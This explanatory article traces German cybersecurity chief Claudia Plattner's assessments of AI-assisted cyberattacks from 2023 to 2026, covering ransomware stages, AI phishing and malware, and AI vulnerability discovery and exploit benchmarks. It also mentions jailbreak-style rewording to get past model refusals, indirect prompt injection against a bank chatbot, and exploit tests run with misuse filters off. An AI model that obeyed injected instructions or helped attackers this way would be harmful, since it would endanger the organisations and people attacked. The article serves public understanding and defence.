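# Claudia Plattner on AI-enabled cyberattacks, 2023 to 2026

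## Claudia Plattner's office and how a cyberattack works

Claudia Plattner is the president of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's federal cybersecurity authority. Since 2024 she has publicly assessed how artificial intelligence (AI) changes cyberattacks, and her assessment has grown more serious. In 2024 she described AI as a way to improve known kinds of attacks. In 2026 she warned of AI that finds flaws in software and exploits them.

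Plattner, born in Mainz in 1973, is a mathematician with degrees from the Technical University of Darmstadt and Tulane University, according to her official BSI biography. She was chief information officer of DB Systel, the IT company of the railway Deutsche Bahn, before moving to the European Central Bank (ECB) in July 2021 as director general for information systems. The ECB (2023) said her directorate developed the bank's own systems and those it shares with Europe's national central banks, and handled security policy. Her experience is in running large IT operations rather than in AI research. She became president of the BSI on 1 July 2023, the first woman to lead one of the Interior Ministry's security agencies, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Germany picks first female president of BSI cybersecurity agency*.

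### What the BSI does

The BSI Act, whose first section appears in LexMea's *BSIG 2025* (2025), makes the BSI the central body for information security at national level, places it under the Interior Ministry and requires it to base its work on scientific and technical findings. The government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025), had limited that requirement to the BSI's work for federal ministries. The wording now in force covers all of the BSI's tasks, so Plattner's office is legally required to base its public assessments on such findings too.

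The bill lists 29 tasks for the BSI. The BSI defends the federal government's own IT, tests and certifies products, and advises and warns manufacturers, companies and consumers. Anyone may tell the BSI, anonymously if they prefer, about a vulnerability (a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use), malware (software written to do harm) or an attack. The BSI evaluates these reports and can pass warnings on to the public.

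Reporting is compulsory for some organisations, and the new Act has increased their number. It took effect on 6 December 2025, more than a year late, according to the law firm SZA's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Bereich Cybersicherheit* (2026). It raised the number of regulated organisations from around 4,500 to around 29,500, according to Euro Security's *Cybersecurity law* (2025), and all of them must report significant security incidents to the BSI. The BSI also supervises the companies among them and acts as chief information security officer for the federal administration, according to Euro Security's *BSI:NIS-2 implementation* (2025). Plattner told the magazine of the IT company Bechtle, in *Quantum computing is shaking up the status quo*, that the BSI's situation room becomes "the hub to which all the key information flows" in a serious incident.

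Her assessments carry weight mainly because few people in Germany see as many attacks. But the reports have limits. Before December 2025, the compulsory ones came from a much smaller group, and victims can only report what they notice. An incident report also describes what happened to a system, which often doesn't show whether a person or an AI model wrote the message or code behind it.

The BSI, unlike its British counterpart, is not affiliated with the intelligence services or the police, but it is a government department and its independence can come into question, as The Record's *Germany’s new cyber chief to ‘intensify and focus’ work shaping European rules* reported from Plattner's inauguration in 2023. The BSI does work with both, and the 2025 bill printed by the Deutscher Bundestag lists support for the federal police and the intelligence services among its tasks. Plattner's predecessor,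 Arne Schönbohm, had lost the post after a satirical television programme accused him of links to a business connected with Russian intelligence. The complaints against him were not upheld. Plattner said at the inauguration that she wanted the BSI to be "always able to put facts on the table", and accepted that the ministry might see the same matter differently.

The BSI's powers have grown during her term. In July 2023 it could offer only administrative assistance during an attack, according to The Record's *Germany must be able to defend itself, warns new cybersecurity chief*. In November 2026 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted to let the BSI and two federal police authorities redirect data traffic, prohibit the operation of risky IT systems, and read, delete or modify data, as *Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence* (2026) reported. The Bundesrat, which represents the federal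 states, has since agreed, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026). A BSI president who describes a worsening threat also makes the case for a stronger BSI, even if unintentionally, which is a reason to examine the evidence separately, though not to disbelieve her.

Plattner's own statements come from interviews, talks and press appearances. The BSI also publishes an annual situation report (Lagebericht). The latest, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026), covers July 2025 to June 2026. Plattner and the interior minister each contributed a foreword, but the findings are the agency's.

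### The stages of a ransomware attack

Ransomware is malware that blocks access to data and systems, mostly by encrypting them, so that the attacker can demand a ransom for their release. The BSI classes it as an attack on availability and a form of digital extortion. In her slides *Herausforderungen der Künstlichen Intelligenz im Kontext der Cybersicherheitsentwicklung* (19 April 2024), Plattner used ransomware as her example of an attack that AI can assist. A survey by the digital industry association Bitkom, *Jedes fünfte Ransomware-Opfer hat schon einmal Lösegeld gezahlt* (2026), found that 45 percent of companies had suffered a ransomware attack. Of those, 20 percent had paid a ransom, in some cases millions of euros.

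Attackers begin with reconnaissance, the search for targets. They do much of this by scanning, in which a program contacts large numbers of internet addresses and records which systems answer and what software they seem to run. Criminals choose victims opportunistically, mainly by how exposed and vulnerable they are, according to the BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026). A small firm with a neglected server may therefore be more likely to become a victim than a large one with well-maintained systems. Running a scan takes little skill because the tools already exist, but interpreting the results takes more, since the attacker must recognise which of many thousands of answers point to software with a usable flaw and which owners could afford a ransom.

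**Entry by phishing.** Social engineering means deceiving people into giving access, information or money. Phishing does this with messages that appear to come from a trusted sender. An employee might receive what looks like an invoice from a regular supplier and start the malware by opening the attachment. To write such a message, the attacker needs a good command of the victim's language, a believable pretext and some knowledge of the company. This research takes time for each recipient, so a human attacker has to choose between sending many crude messages and sending a few convincing ones.

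**Entry by an exploit.** An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, and an attack made this way is called an exploitation attack. It doesn't require an employee to open anything. The attacker must understand the flaw in detail and develop a method that works reliably on the victim's system. Finding an unreported flaw is specialist work. The task is easier once the manufacturer has released an update, because the update gives clues to the flaw, but the attacker must then strike before organisations install it. People without these skills can use exploits that others have written. The BSI reported in 2026 that attackers had for several years been moving away from malware sent by e-mail and towards exploiting systems they can reach from the internet.

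**Spread inside the network.** The attackers now control one computer, which is rarely their final target. The book chapter *Taktik, Tools und Vorgehen der Angreifer* (2023) describes the typical next steps. The attackers obtain higher rights on that computer and install a remote access trojan, malware that keeps a way in open for them. They then move through the internal network (lateral movement) and look for a way to gain the highest rights in the whole IT infrastructure. Bavaria's IT security office, the Landesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, notes that lateral movement may repeat several times, with greater rights each time. This stage depends heavily on experience because networks differ. The attackers have to work out during the attack how the company manages its accounts, and decide what to try next on incomplete information, all without being noticed.

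**Theft and encryption of data.** Many attackers copy data before they encrypt it. They need to find material whose publication would hurt the victim, such as contracts or patient records, and may have to search a very large number of files in a language they do not read. Encrypting the data can be easier because criminals can buy ready-made ransomware much as they would ordinary software, the Landesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik explains. This is known as ransomware as a service. Security software can detect and stop some encryption, but attackers develop new ways to evade new detection methods. As an example of the possible consequences, the government's explanation of its 2025 bill describes a hospital that cannot admit emergency patients for days because its servers are encrypted.

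**Extortion.** The attacker now demands money to restore access and often also threatens to publish the stolen data, which is called double extortion. A company with good backups can restore its systems without paying, but backups don't prevent the attacker from publishing the data. The attacker has to judge how much the victim can pay, negotiate, and collect the money without revealing their identity.

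One person rarely has to master all of this. According to the BSI, attackers have become more professional and divided up the work, which has significantly lowered the barriers to ransomware attacks and drawn in more perpetrators. People with little skill could already buy part of what they lacked. To put attacks within their reach, AI would have to make that help cheaper or faster, or supply the skills that are hardest to buy. One of those skills is probably judging what to do inside an unfamiliar network.

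### The five dimensions of the BSI's assessment

The BSI's annual situation report describes IT security in five dimensions and illustrates them with a web server, the computer that delivers a website. Suppose a company's server is reachable from the internet and lacks the latest security update.

| Dimension | BSI's German term | Heading in the BSI's English summary | The unpatched web server |
|---|---|---|---|
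| Threat | Bedrohung | Threats | Malware that can use the flaw, or the criminal who sends it |
| Attack surface | Angriffsfläche | Attack Surface | The server |
| Exposure to attack | Gefährdung | Threat Landscape | The attack, once the malware reaches the server |
| Damage | Schadwirkung | Types of Impact | A leak of customer data |
| Resilience | Resilienz | Resilience | The state of the security updates |

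An organisation is exposed only where a threat meets an attack surface. If the company takes the server off the internet, the malware still exists but can no longer reach it from there. If the company installs the update and leaves the server online, attackers may still try, but they can no longer get in through this flaw. Resilience is an organisation's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks, so it includes tested backups and a practised emergency plan as well as updates. Euro Security quoted Plattner in December 2025 as saying that the amended BSI Act would "noticeably and measurably improve our country's resilience".

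The English headings in the BSI's summary use "Threats" for what attackers have at their disposal and "Threat Landscape" for the attacks that actually occur. English readers can easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about the other.

AI can affect any of the five. A model that helps criminals write exploits adds to the threat. A company that connects a new AI service to the internet increases its attack surface, and one that uses AI to detect intruders sooner improves its resilience. A greater threat therefore does not by itself prove greater damage, and each needs separate evidence. The BSI now also combines attack surfaces, attacks and damage in a single figure, the BSI Cyber Index.

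### Attacks using AI among the BSI's fields of work

Plattner's slides of April 2024 divide the BSI's work on AI into five fields. Four of them deal with security in the narrower sense:

- AI for defence, which means using AI methods to prevent, detect and respond to cyberattacks
- security of AI systems, where the BSI studies new kinds of threat to these systems and develops countermeasures
- standards for AI, including the criteria, methods and tools for testing whether a system is secure and trustworthy
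- attacks using AI, where the BSI follows AI-driven and AI-supported methods of attacking IT systems and infrastructure, and again develops countermeasures.

The fifth field, consumer protection, covers the safe and transparent use of AI in consumer products and people's ability to judge those products.

A bank can run into several of these fields at once. If it uses a model to spot unusual logins, that is AI for defence. If somebody hides instructions in a document so that the bank's chatbot reveals confidential data when it processes the text, the problem is securing an AI system. The slides list this technique as indirect prompt injection. If a criminal uses a model to write a phishing message to the bank's staff, that is an attack using AI, even if the bank uses no AI.

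Attacks using AI involve two kinds of system. A large language model is an AI model trained on text that can write and analyse prose and program code. A criminal can ask it for a message or a piece of code, but still has to decide what to do with the answer. An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little human direction. It could in principle also make the decisions between steps, including those an attacker must make inside a network.

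## 2023 and 2024: AI improves known attacks

Plattner presented her first annual situation report in November 2023, four months after taking office. She called the situation "worrying" and asked for faster work on reducing the risks of AI, according to Computer & Automation's *BSI sees major threat from cybercrime*. B2B Cyber Security's account of the report cited attackers' targeted use of AI tools and their division of labour as signs of how professional they had become. In her foreword, however, Plattner mentioned AI only as one of the key technologies that the BSI helps to develop. Her concerns there were vulnerabilities, new methods of attack, the trade in criminal services and, above all, ransomware.

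The BSI analysed AI in a chapter of its report *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2023* (2023), which covers June 2022 to June 2023 and so includes the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The agency expected attackers to use language models mainly to carry out known kinds of attack more often, faster and with better text. It also saw a new danger in the models that companies install for their own use. An intruder normally has to work from system to system inside a network, but might in future manipulate a company model that has wide knowledge and access rights.

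The BSI worded most of these points as expectations. It counted an average of 250,000 new malware variants a day, 22 percent fewer than in the previous period, and described the drop as a return to normal after large waves of the malware Emotet. It called the future balance between attackers and defenders unpredictable, but suspected that whichever side used AI first would have the better chances. It also feared that if AI brought in many unskilled attackers, who are easier to identify, police might have less time to investigate the skilled ones.

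### The research paper of April 2024

The BSI set out its assessment more fully in a research paper dated 23 April 2024, *How is AI changing the cyber threat landscape?* (2024). The BSI considered it unclear how disruptive the AI trend would be. The German IT news service heise online, which had exclusive early access to the paper, quoted its findings at length in *BSI*. On 30 April, the technology association Silicon Saxony published a summary, *BSI* (2024), with a statement by Plattner.

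The BSI identified AI applications that attackers could already obtain and assessed how the threat might develop. Because it did not set out to count attacks, its paper is mainly about the threat, as its situation reports use the term, and much less about the attacks that actually occur. Apart from general productivity gains, the BSI saw malicious use of AI particularly in social engineering and in writing malicious code.

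Plattner had told an audience much the same a few days earlier, writing in her slides of 19 April 2024 that attackers were already using AI, which made them faster and let them work on a larger scale and across language barriers. In her example of a ransomware attack, AI helps to write the malware, analyse and exploit vulnerabilities, tailor messages to their recipients and evaluate stolen data. It can even help the victim pay the ransom in cryptocurrency. Her list does not include movement inside the victim's network, the stage that depends most on an attacker's judgement.

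### Phishing and other social engineering

A language model can write a fluent message in a language the attacker barely knows and tailor it to what the attacker knows about the recipient. Each additional message takes almost no work, so attackers no longer have to choose between sending many messages and sending good ones.

According to heise online, the BSI wrote in April 2024 that AI made phishing of "unprecedented quality" possible. Checking for spelling mistakes and odd phrasing was no longer enough to recognise a fraudulent message.

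The Emotet malware is an example of what AI could improve. In 2018 it read the e-mail on infected computers and automatically answered real messages, adding a link to more malware. The replies often contained inconsistencies, such as switching between the formal and informal German words for "you", according to *Künstliche Intelligenz im Security-Kontext* by the security consultancy cirosec. A language model can use the earlier conversation to write a more plausible reply. But cirosec considers AI-written texts no better than those a person would write for a chosen victim. The "unprecedented quality" is therefore best understood as a claim about mass phishing, which used to be much cruder.

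Social engineering also works by voice. The BSI warned in its 2023 report that lay people could produce fake recordings that sounded like well-known politicians. It expected that people in online meetings would soon be unable to tell whether they were speaking to a real person. Telephone fraud is limited because a human caller can deceive only one person at a time, but an AI system that conducts the conversation can remove that limit.

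This finding had the best support of any in the paper at the time. Researchers had shown that people with IT expertise but without other relevant skills could use generative AI to write more convincing phishing e-mails, according to the survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025). It was still unknown how much real phishing came from a model, because a well-written e-mail does not show whether a person or a model wrote it. Simple victim counts can't settle this either. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Cybersicherheit* (Ekelhart, Goldenits et al., 2025) cites a 2024 study by the consultancy KPMG in which nearly all the Austrian companies surveyed had experienced attacks such as phishing, malware and social engineering. A figure that high can hardly rise further, even if the attacks become much more convincing.

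Some older advice still applied. In *KI-gestützte Cyberangriffe und Verteidigungsstrategien* (2024), the cybersecurity agency of Baden-Württemberg (CSBW) continued to recommend checking for the typical features of phishing and being careful with unknown senders. It also advised people to share little personal data, which makes sense against AI because a model can only personalise a message with details it has.

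### Writing malware

Models trained on program code can write programs, including harmful ones. AI companies train their models to refuse to write harmful programs, but the BSI pointed out in 2023 that users might be able to get around this with suitably worded instructions. Like other programmers, criminal programmers can also use coding assistants to work faster and with less prior knowledge.

AI can also alter existing malware. Security software recognises known programs more easily than new ones, so an altered version may escape detection at first. If a model can rewrite the same program many times, defenders have less time to learn to recognise each version.

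In April 2024 the BSI said that language models could write simple malware. It had found no AI that could independently write advanced, previously unknown malware or use complicated methods to disguise it. Automatically adapting existing malware was still mainly a research topic, although Silicon Saxony mentions the first proofs of concept.

Laboratory results from 2023 were mixed. *Network Intrusion Detection* describes one experiment in which GPT-3 had difficulty producing complex malware from simple instructions, and another in which language models generated complex and varied malware. In a third, researchers had a model create malware such as WannaCry, NotPetya and Ryuk. All three were well known long before the experiment, so recreating them didn't require inventing something new, and the result is compatible with the BSI's position. However, the BSI based that position on not having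 found a more capable system. This is weaker evidence than a test showing that models fail, especially since criminals have reason to keep a good tool secret.

Malware statistics are little help in settling the question. The BSI counts every version with a unique checksum, or digital fingerprint, as a new variant, so even a trivial change adds to the total. Criminals could already produce variants automatically without language models. As late as 2026, cirosec saw no effect of AI in the malware figures.

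### Searching for vulnerabilities

A model can examine a program's source code, the text its programmers wrote, and point out passages that look like known kinds of error. When the manufacturer keeps the source code secret, as many do, an analyst must first reconstruct how the finished program works, which is called reverse engineering. The BSI noted in 2024 that some projects already used language models to automate reverse engineering, but that the results varied greatly with the complexity of the code and how well its makers had disguised it.

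The BSI said that AI did not yet independently find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that have no security update yet. In 2023, the agency had written that models could help people search for existing vulnerabilities and find or create a suitable exploit with less knowledge of the usual tools, but a person still directed that work. The BSI's assessment of zero-day vulnerabilities was soon outdated, since AI began to find them in practice before the end of 2024.

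Anyone can read the source code of open-source software, so an attacker can have a model examine it without reverse engineering. In her statement of 30 April 2024, Plattner called it crucial that open-source projects use AI tools themselves "before malicious actors do".

### Autonomous attacks

An attack rarely works on the first attempt, as the computer scientist Thorsten Holz explains in the Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity*. The attacker has to test, understand why something failed and adjust. An AI agent would have to do all of this alone at each stage of the attack.

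In April 2024, the BSI knew of no tool that automated the whole process from choosing a target to breaking into it. According to the paper, as quoted by heise online, agents able to "independently compromise any infrastructure" did not yet exist and were unlikely to in the near future. The summary published by Silicon Saxony uses the stronger wording "highly unlikely".

AI could already take over parts of an attack. It could map a victim's systems and their possible weak points, although well-protected systems would usually detect this. It could also guess passwords. Models that attackers trained on real passwords from leaked databases had a higher success rate than lists of ordinary words. AI had also become much better at solving captchas, the puzzles websites use to try to keep out automated visitors.

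The evidence on complete attacks came from research into penetration testing, in which specialists look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with the owner's permission. The literature review *When LLMs Meet Cybersecurity* (2024) describes PentestGPT, a tool with separate modules for different roles in a testing team. Another system, CIPHER, was trained on more than 300 written accounts of vulnerable machines and hacking techniques. The BSI expected more projects of this kind but did not say when they would move beyond demonstrations.

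Other specialists had reached a similar conclusion before ChatGPT existed. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) cites an earlier survey that found AI "not mature enough" for attacks without human supervision, and whose view of the near future dated from 2021. The BSI's caution was therefore in line with expert opinion, but that opinion was old, and the models had changed a great deal since.

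### Lower barriers to entry

The BSI also concluded that generative AI lowers the barriers to cyberattacks, which follows largely from the findings on phishing and malware. Someone who cannot write good German can have a model write a phishing message, and someone who programs badly can get help with malware code. In 2023 the BSI had expected such help to increase the number of people able to produce malware.

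AI's contribution is harder to measure because criminals could already buy ransomware, stolen access and help with ransom negotiations. Investigators would need to know how many attackers were newcomers and whether they could have carried out their attacks without AI, but incident reports seldom include that information.

In 2024 AI was probably more useful for attacking many poorly protected organisations than for breaking into a particular, well-protected one. A Swiss assessment, BFH's *KI verändert die Bedrohungslandschaft, aber nicht die Bedrohung selbst*, considers lower barriers for attackers almost certain but expects targeted attacks to require a deep understanding of the victim's systems for a long time.

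### The forecast of "no significant breakthroughs"

When the paper was released, Plattner said in a statement published by Silicon Saxony that the BSI expected "no significant breakthroughs" in AI, particularly in large language models, in the "near future". This prediction was broader than the paper's forecast about autonomous agents, which concerned one possible use of AI. She presented it as an assumption behind the BSI's "current assessment", so the agency's reassurance about autonomous agents also depended on it.

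The forecast dates from 30 April 2024, but Plattner did not say how long the "near future" would last or what would count as a significant breakthrough. It can only be checked once somebody supplies both. The paper itself offers a reasonable measure, because the BSI listed what AI could not yet do:

- write advanced, previously unknown malware by itself
- independently find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities
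- carry out an attack on any infrastructure without human help, from choosing the target to breaking in.

If a model gained one of these abilities within, say, two years, the forecast was wrong in the respect that matters most to the BSI. Two years is a generous reading of "near future", but a forecast for a shorter period would be much less useful for planning security measures.

By a looser standard, doubts arose within months. OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, and it did far better on programming tests than o1, which had appeared only that autumn. Whether that was a breakthrough or rapid but ordinary progress depends on the definition. In October 2025, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, described AI agents as improving at all phases of cyberattacks "faster than most of us expected". Others had evidently shared the BSI's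 expectations, and the BSI revised its assessment in 2026.

When the paper came out, heise online called the BSI strikingly less alarmist than its British counterpart, the National Cyber Security Centre. The British agency had warned in January 2024 that AI would cause massive problems in the short term, particularly through ransomware, and that these would grow considerably from 2025. Both agencies expected AI to help attackers, but differed mainly on how soon and how much. Heer (2024), in *Cyberattacks using generative AI*, quotes a security specialist who had "seen specific attacks already" by late April, which fits Plattner's own slides and does not contradict the BSI.

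### Keeping up with attackers

Although Plattner was calm about breakthroughs, she did not think defenders could wait. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, she had named three things they needed to keep up, according to the BSI's *Claudia Plattner discussed with security experts the risks associated with hybrid threats* (2024).

Plattner said that with AI, attackers could exploit a new vulnerability in "days or even hours", so defences had to work at least as quickly. Her warning sounds more alarming than the paper that followed in April, but the two need not conflict. Once a vulnerability is public, an attacker no longer has to discover it and can use AI to develop an exploit sooner. According to cirosec, the time between publication and exploitation fell to an average of five days in 2024. The decline supports her concern about speed but does not show that AI was the cause.

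Attackers can use prompt injection to make a language model reveal sensitive data. Plattner wanted organisations to store only necessary information in AI tools and to stop unauthorised people from using those tools to reach the organisation's other information. This concerns the security of AI systems rather than attacks that use AI.

Plattner thought that defenders needed enough specialists who understood AI, and that public-private cooperation was essential for this. She repeated the point in April, calling for business, science and politics to pool their knowledge across national borders because skilled workers were scarce. heise online suspected that she was also alluding to the long dispute over how far the BSI should take charge of IT security for the federal states as well as the federal government.

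In her April statement, Plattner listed practical ways to meet the demand for speed: installing updates faster, configuring systems more securely and detecting attacks earlier. These measures do not require AI, although she said it was already helping. An organisation could therefore follow her advice even if it doubted her forecast.

### The November 2024 report

Plattner and the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, presented the next annual situation report on 12 November 2024, according to MyBusinessFuture's *BSI Report* (2026). In her foreword to the BSI's *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2024* (2024), which covers July 2023 to June 2024, Plattner wrote that attackers were becoming better and faster, but that defenders were too, and that Germany was "not defenceless". She mentioned AI only when she listed AI-boosted disinformation campaigns among the attacks on democracy. Her example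 of why action was needed was the worldwide IT failure of 19 July 2024, which was caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not by an attacker.

The BSI moved its chapter on language models from the report's part on threats to its part on the attack surface. The chapter still covered misuse of the models but began with their own vulnerabilities. AI plays no role in the summary's account of ransomware groups, even though the BSI found that criminals had become more capable. They increasingly switched off security software with special malware that they could buy as a service. The group behind the ransomware Clop had the resources to find zero-day vulnerabilities and steal data through them. Newly reported vulnerabilities also rose to an average of 78 a day in 2023, from 68 in the previous report.

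## 2025 to summer 2026: exposed systems and models that find vulnerabilities

Plattner and the new interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, presented the next annual situation report, covering July 2024 to June 2025, on 11 November 2025. According to Bayern Innovativ's *Threat situation remains at a high level* (2025), the BSI found that the threat had stabilised after worsening steadily in previous years, but remained high because companies and public bodies still made things far too easy for attackers. The BSI named "insufficiently protected attack surfaces" as the main driver of the risk, according to Euro Security's *IT Security Status Report 2025* (2025).

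### Attackers choose the easiest targets

"Essentially, any institution or individual accessible via the internet is potentially at risk," Plattner said, according to osna.fm's *Germany's Cybersecurity Remains Vulnerable, BSI Warns*. She added that attackers look for the most vulnerable systems, which they can find with little effort by scanning. Plattner saw reducing the attack surface as defenders' main way to protect themselves, because they can decide which of their systems are reachable from the internet and how quickly they install updates, but can do little about the number of criminals or the quality of their tools.

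The argument is stronger for a single company than for Germany as a whole. When one company patches faster than others, attackers may move on to those that are easier to attack. The country gains only if so many organisations improve that easy targets become scarce.

The BSI counted an average of 119 new vulnerabilities a day, 24 percent more than in the previous period. Exploitation of vulnerabilities rose by 38 percent, according to mgm technology partners' *BSI IT Status Report 2025*. The daily average counts flaws that became known during the year, many of which had been in the software for much longer, so it is a better measure of defenders' update workload than of how insecure software is.

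There is less evidence that attackers prefer weak targets. Small and medium-sized companies accounted for 80 percent of reported attacks, but nearly all German companies are small or medium-sized, so that share alone does not show a preference. The AfD parliamentary group asked the federal government for better proof. In its answer, *Lagebericht 2025 des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik* (2025), the government said that successful attacks on large companies were falling while incidents at smaller ones were rising. It had no comparable police figures for earlier years and relied partly on reports by the IT company Coveware and on conversations with specialists.

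The government had firmer figures on how vulnerable companies were. Those that took a basic security check met, on average, only about 56 percent of the check's minimum requirements. In a separate survey, around 90 percent of small and medium-sized companies rated their own security as good or very good.

Plattner's argument did not depend on AI. A criminal doesn't need a language model to scan for servers with a known flaw, and the remedy is the same whether or not he uses one. Security.Table's *BSI Report 2025* (2025) mentioned AI among the report's themes as a means of manipulation, which is close to what the BSI had already written about social engineering and disinformation.

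### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. One vulnerability in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years, according to *Fears of new waves of attacks due to Anthropic’s AI model* (Sievers, 2026). Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release and instead gave selected companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools.

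Within days, Plattner said she expected "upheavals in dealing with security vulnerabilities", according to heise online's *Anthropic AI Mythos*. She said the development might, in the medium term, leave no unknown classic software vulnerabilities. Attackers would then have to use other ways in, which she called a paradigm shift. She did not specify those ways in the statement, but stolen passwords, deception and badly configured systems are obvious candidates because none of them requires a programming error.

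The BSI had not tested Mythos at that point. Plattner relied on Anthropic's announcement and a personal conversation in which the developers explained how the model worked. The claims about Mythos's abilities were therefore Anthropic's, and Plattner worked out the consequences. According to Sievers, Michael Waidner, who directs the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, called the published evidence scientifically unsound because the performance tests did not measure the ability to find vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's claim was right, Plattner's 2024 forecast of "no significant breakthroughs" had held for less than two years.

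She also questioned whether, and for how long, such powerful tools would be available on the open market. A foreign company or government could withhold them from German defenders, which is why Plattner spoke of national and European sovereignty. The companies that Sievers lists as Glasswing participants are all American, and Der Spiegel reported that the US National Security Agency also had early access. Plattner also assumed that the abilities would soon reach a wider public, including criminals and hostile states.

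By May, Plattner had called for wider access to the models, better coordination and an institute for AI and cybersecurity, according to the computer scientist Thorsten Holz in Science Media Center Germany's press briefing *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit?* (2026). Germany is now setting up a security institute for AI. Bitkom wants it to have at least as much money as its British counterpart.

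### Why the same ability helps both sides

A manufacturer and a criminal can give a model the same program and the same task. The manufacturer uses the answer to write a patch to repair the flaw, and the criminal uses it to write an exploit. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin explained at the briefing that a model's ability to write exploits can also help defenders. A working exploit proves that a reported flaw is a real security problem, so developers know which reports to deal with first.

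Mozilla, Firefox's developer, shows how much defenders can gain. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox within two weeks, according to Anthropic, and Mozilla rated 14 of them highly severe. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that after getting access to Mythos, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Holz said Mythos had found about 270 of Mozilla's flaws. This partly answers Waidner, since developers outside Anthropic examined the findings and considered them worth fixing. Jonas Geiping, an AI researcher in Tübingen who also took part in the briefing, cautioned that AI companies tend to count generously, but he too regarded the effect as real.

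Defenders nevertheless have the harder task. A manufacturer has to find the flaw, repair it without breaking anything else and distribute the patch, and then every customer has to install it. An attacker needs only one flaw that works on one unpatched system. Using the best available model does not remove this disadvantage because, as Holz pointed out, different models find different flaws. A defender who has fixed everything one model found may still be vulnerable to an attacker using another.

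Rieck thought attackers had an advantage at the time, though not a huge one. He expected that defenders would have to withstand a wave of newly found vulnerabilities, and that systems would probably be more secure afterwards. This is a milder version of Plattner's forecast. He also said he could prove that no model will ever find all possible vulnerabilities, although one might find nearly all those that matter in practice.

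### The race between patch and exploit

The release of a patch puts anyone who has not yet installed it in more danger, because attackers can compare the program's old and new versions for clues to the flaw. The Anthropic study *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the time between a patch's release and its installation the patch gap.

Suppose a company has 100 Windows computers with the same flaw, and Microsoft publishes the patch on day 0. The timetable below follows Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for distributing updates, which Xiao and colleagues consider fairly fast.

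- On day 0 the company and the attacker can both obtain the patch.
- By day 7 about 90 of the computers have been offered it, but some users have put off the restart that completes the installation.
- On day 11 Windows forces the restart, and the company is protected.

If a company takes 11 days to patch all its computers and a specialist needs 30 days to develop an exploit, the company finishes 19 days before the attacker. If a model needs only one day, the attacker has ten days in which at least some of the computers are still vulnerable, even though the patch is just as good and the company is no slower.

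Allowing thirty days to install an update used to be realistic. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos patches for 21 flaws in the kernel, or core, of Windows. The model developed complete exploits for eight of them, at an average cost of about $2,000. At that speed, it would have finished all eight before any computer in the study's update timetable received the patch. Firefox's source code is public, so attackers can see a fix before users can install it. For the Firefox patches in the study, the median wait for users was 19 days, and Mythos had its first working exploit in just under an hour.

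These tests cover only part of an attack. The Windows flaws give more rights to someone already on the computer, so an attacker would first need another way in. The Firefox tests used only the browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic was also testing its own product, with the safeguards against misuse switched off. Still, even much slower results would take less than the 11 days.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos could trigger 13 of those. Companies that use such ratings to decide which patches can wait may therefore be postponing the wrong ones.

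### The experiments presented by Thorsten Holz

Holz, a scientific director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, presented a broader test on 13 May 2026, which his team had developed with American universities. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. Holz said that Anthropic's announcement had to be read partly as marketing because the company was preparing to go public. His team, he said, wanted to check the models' abilities under controlled conditions.

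The researchers collected 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. For each one, an AI agent received the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent had two hours to write an exploit without human help. To succeed, it had to run code with rights it should not have had and retrieve an otherwise inaccessible secret value. A second AI system checked whether the agent had used the specified flaw, and people decided doubtful cases in most of the experiments.

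The researchers first tested the agents on programs with standard protections, such as the random arrangement of data in memory, switched off. They then repeated the successful cases with the protections on.

| Target | Vulnerabilities | Claude Mythos Preview: exploited without / with protections | GPT-5.5: exploited without / with protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 / 25 | 71 / 10 |
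| Chrome's JavaScript engine | 185 | 38 / 17 | 27 / 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 / 3 | 22 / 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 / 45 | 120 / 21 |

Without protections, Mythos exploited about 17 percent of the flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 13 percent. With protections, the shares fell to 5 and 2 percent. These figures may understate what the models can do. The agents had one attempt each, some of the flaws may not be exploitable, and when the researchers gave Mythos six hours instead of two, it continued to exploit more flaws after the first two hours. According to Holz, a person needs days or weeks to develop one exploit against a browser or kernel. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only in February 2026, produced 15 exploits.

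Holz's team had no direct access to the two strongest models. Anthropic and OpenAI ran the tests with their misuse filters switched off, and his team analysed the results they provided. With OpenAI's normal filters in place, every attempt by GPT-5.5 failed, so an ordinary customer could not simply have repeated the experiment.

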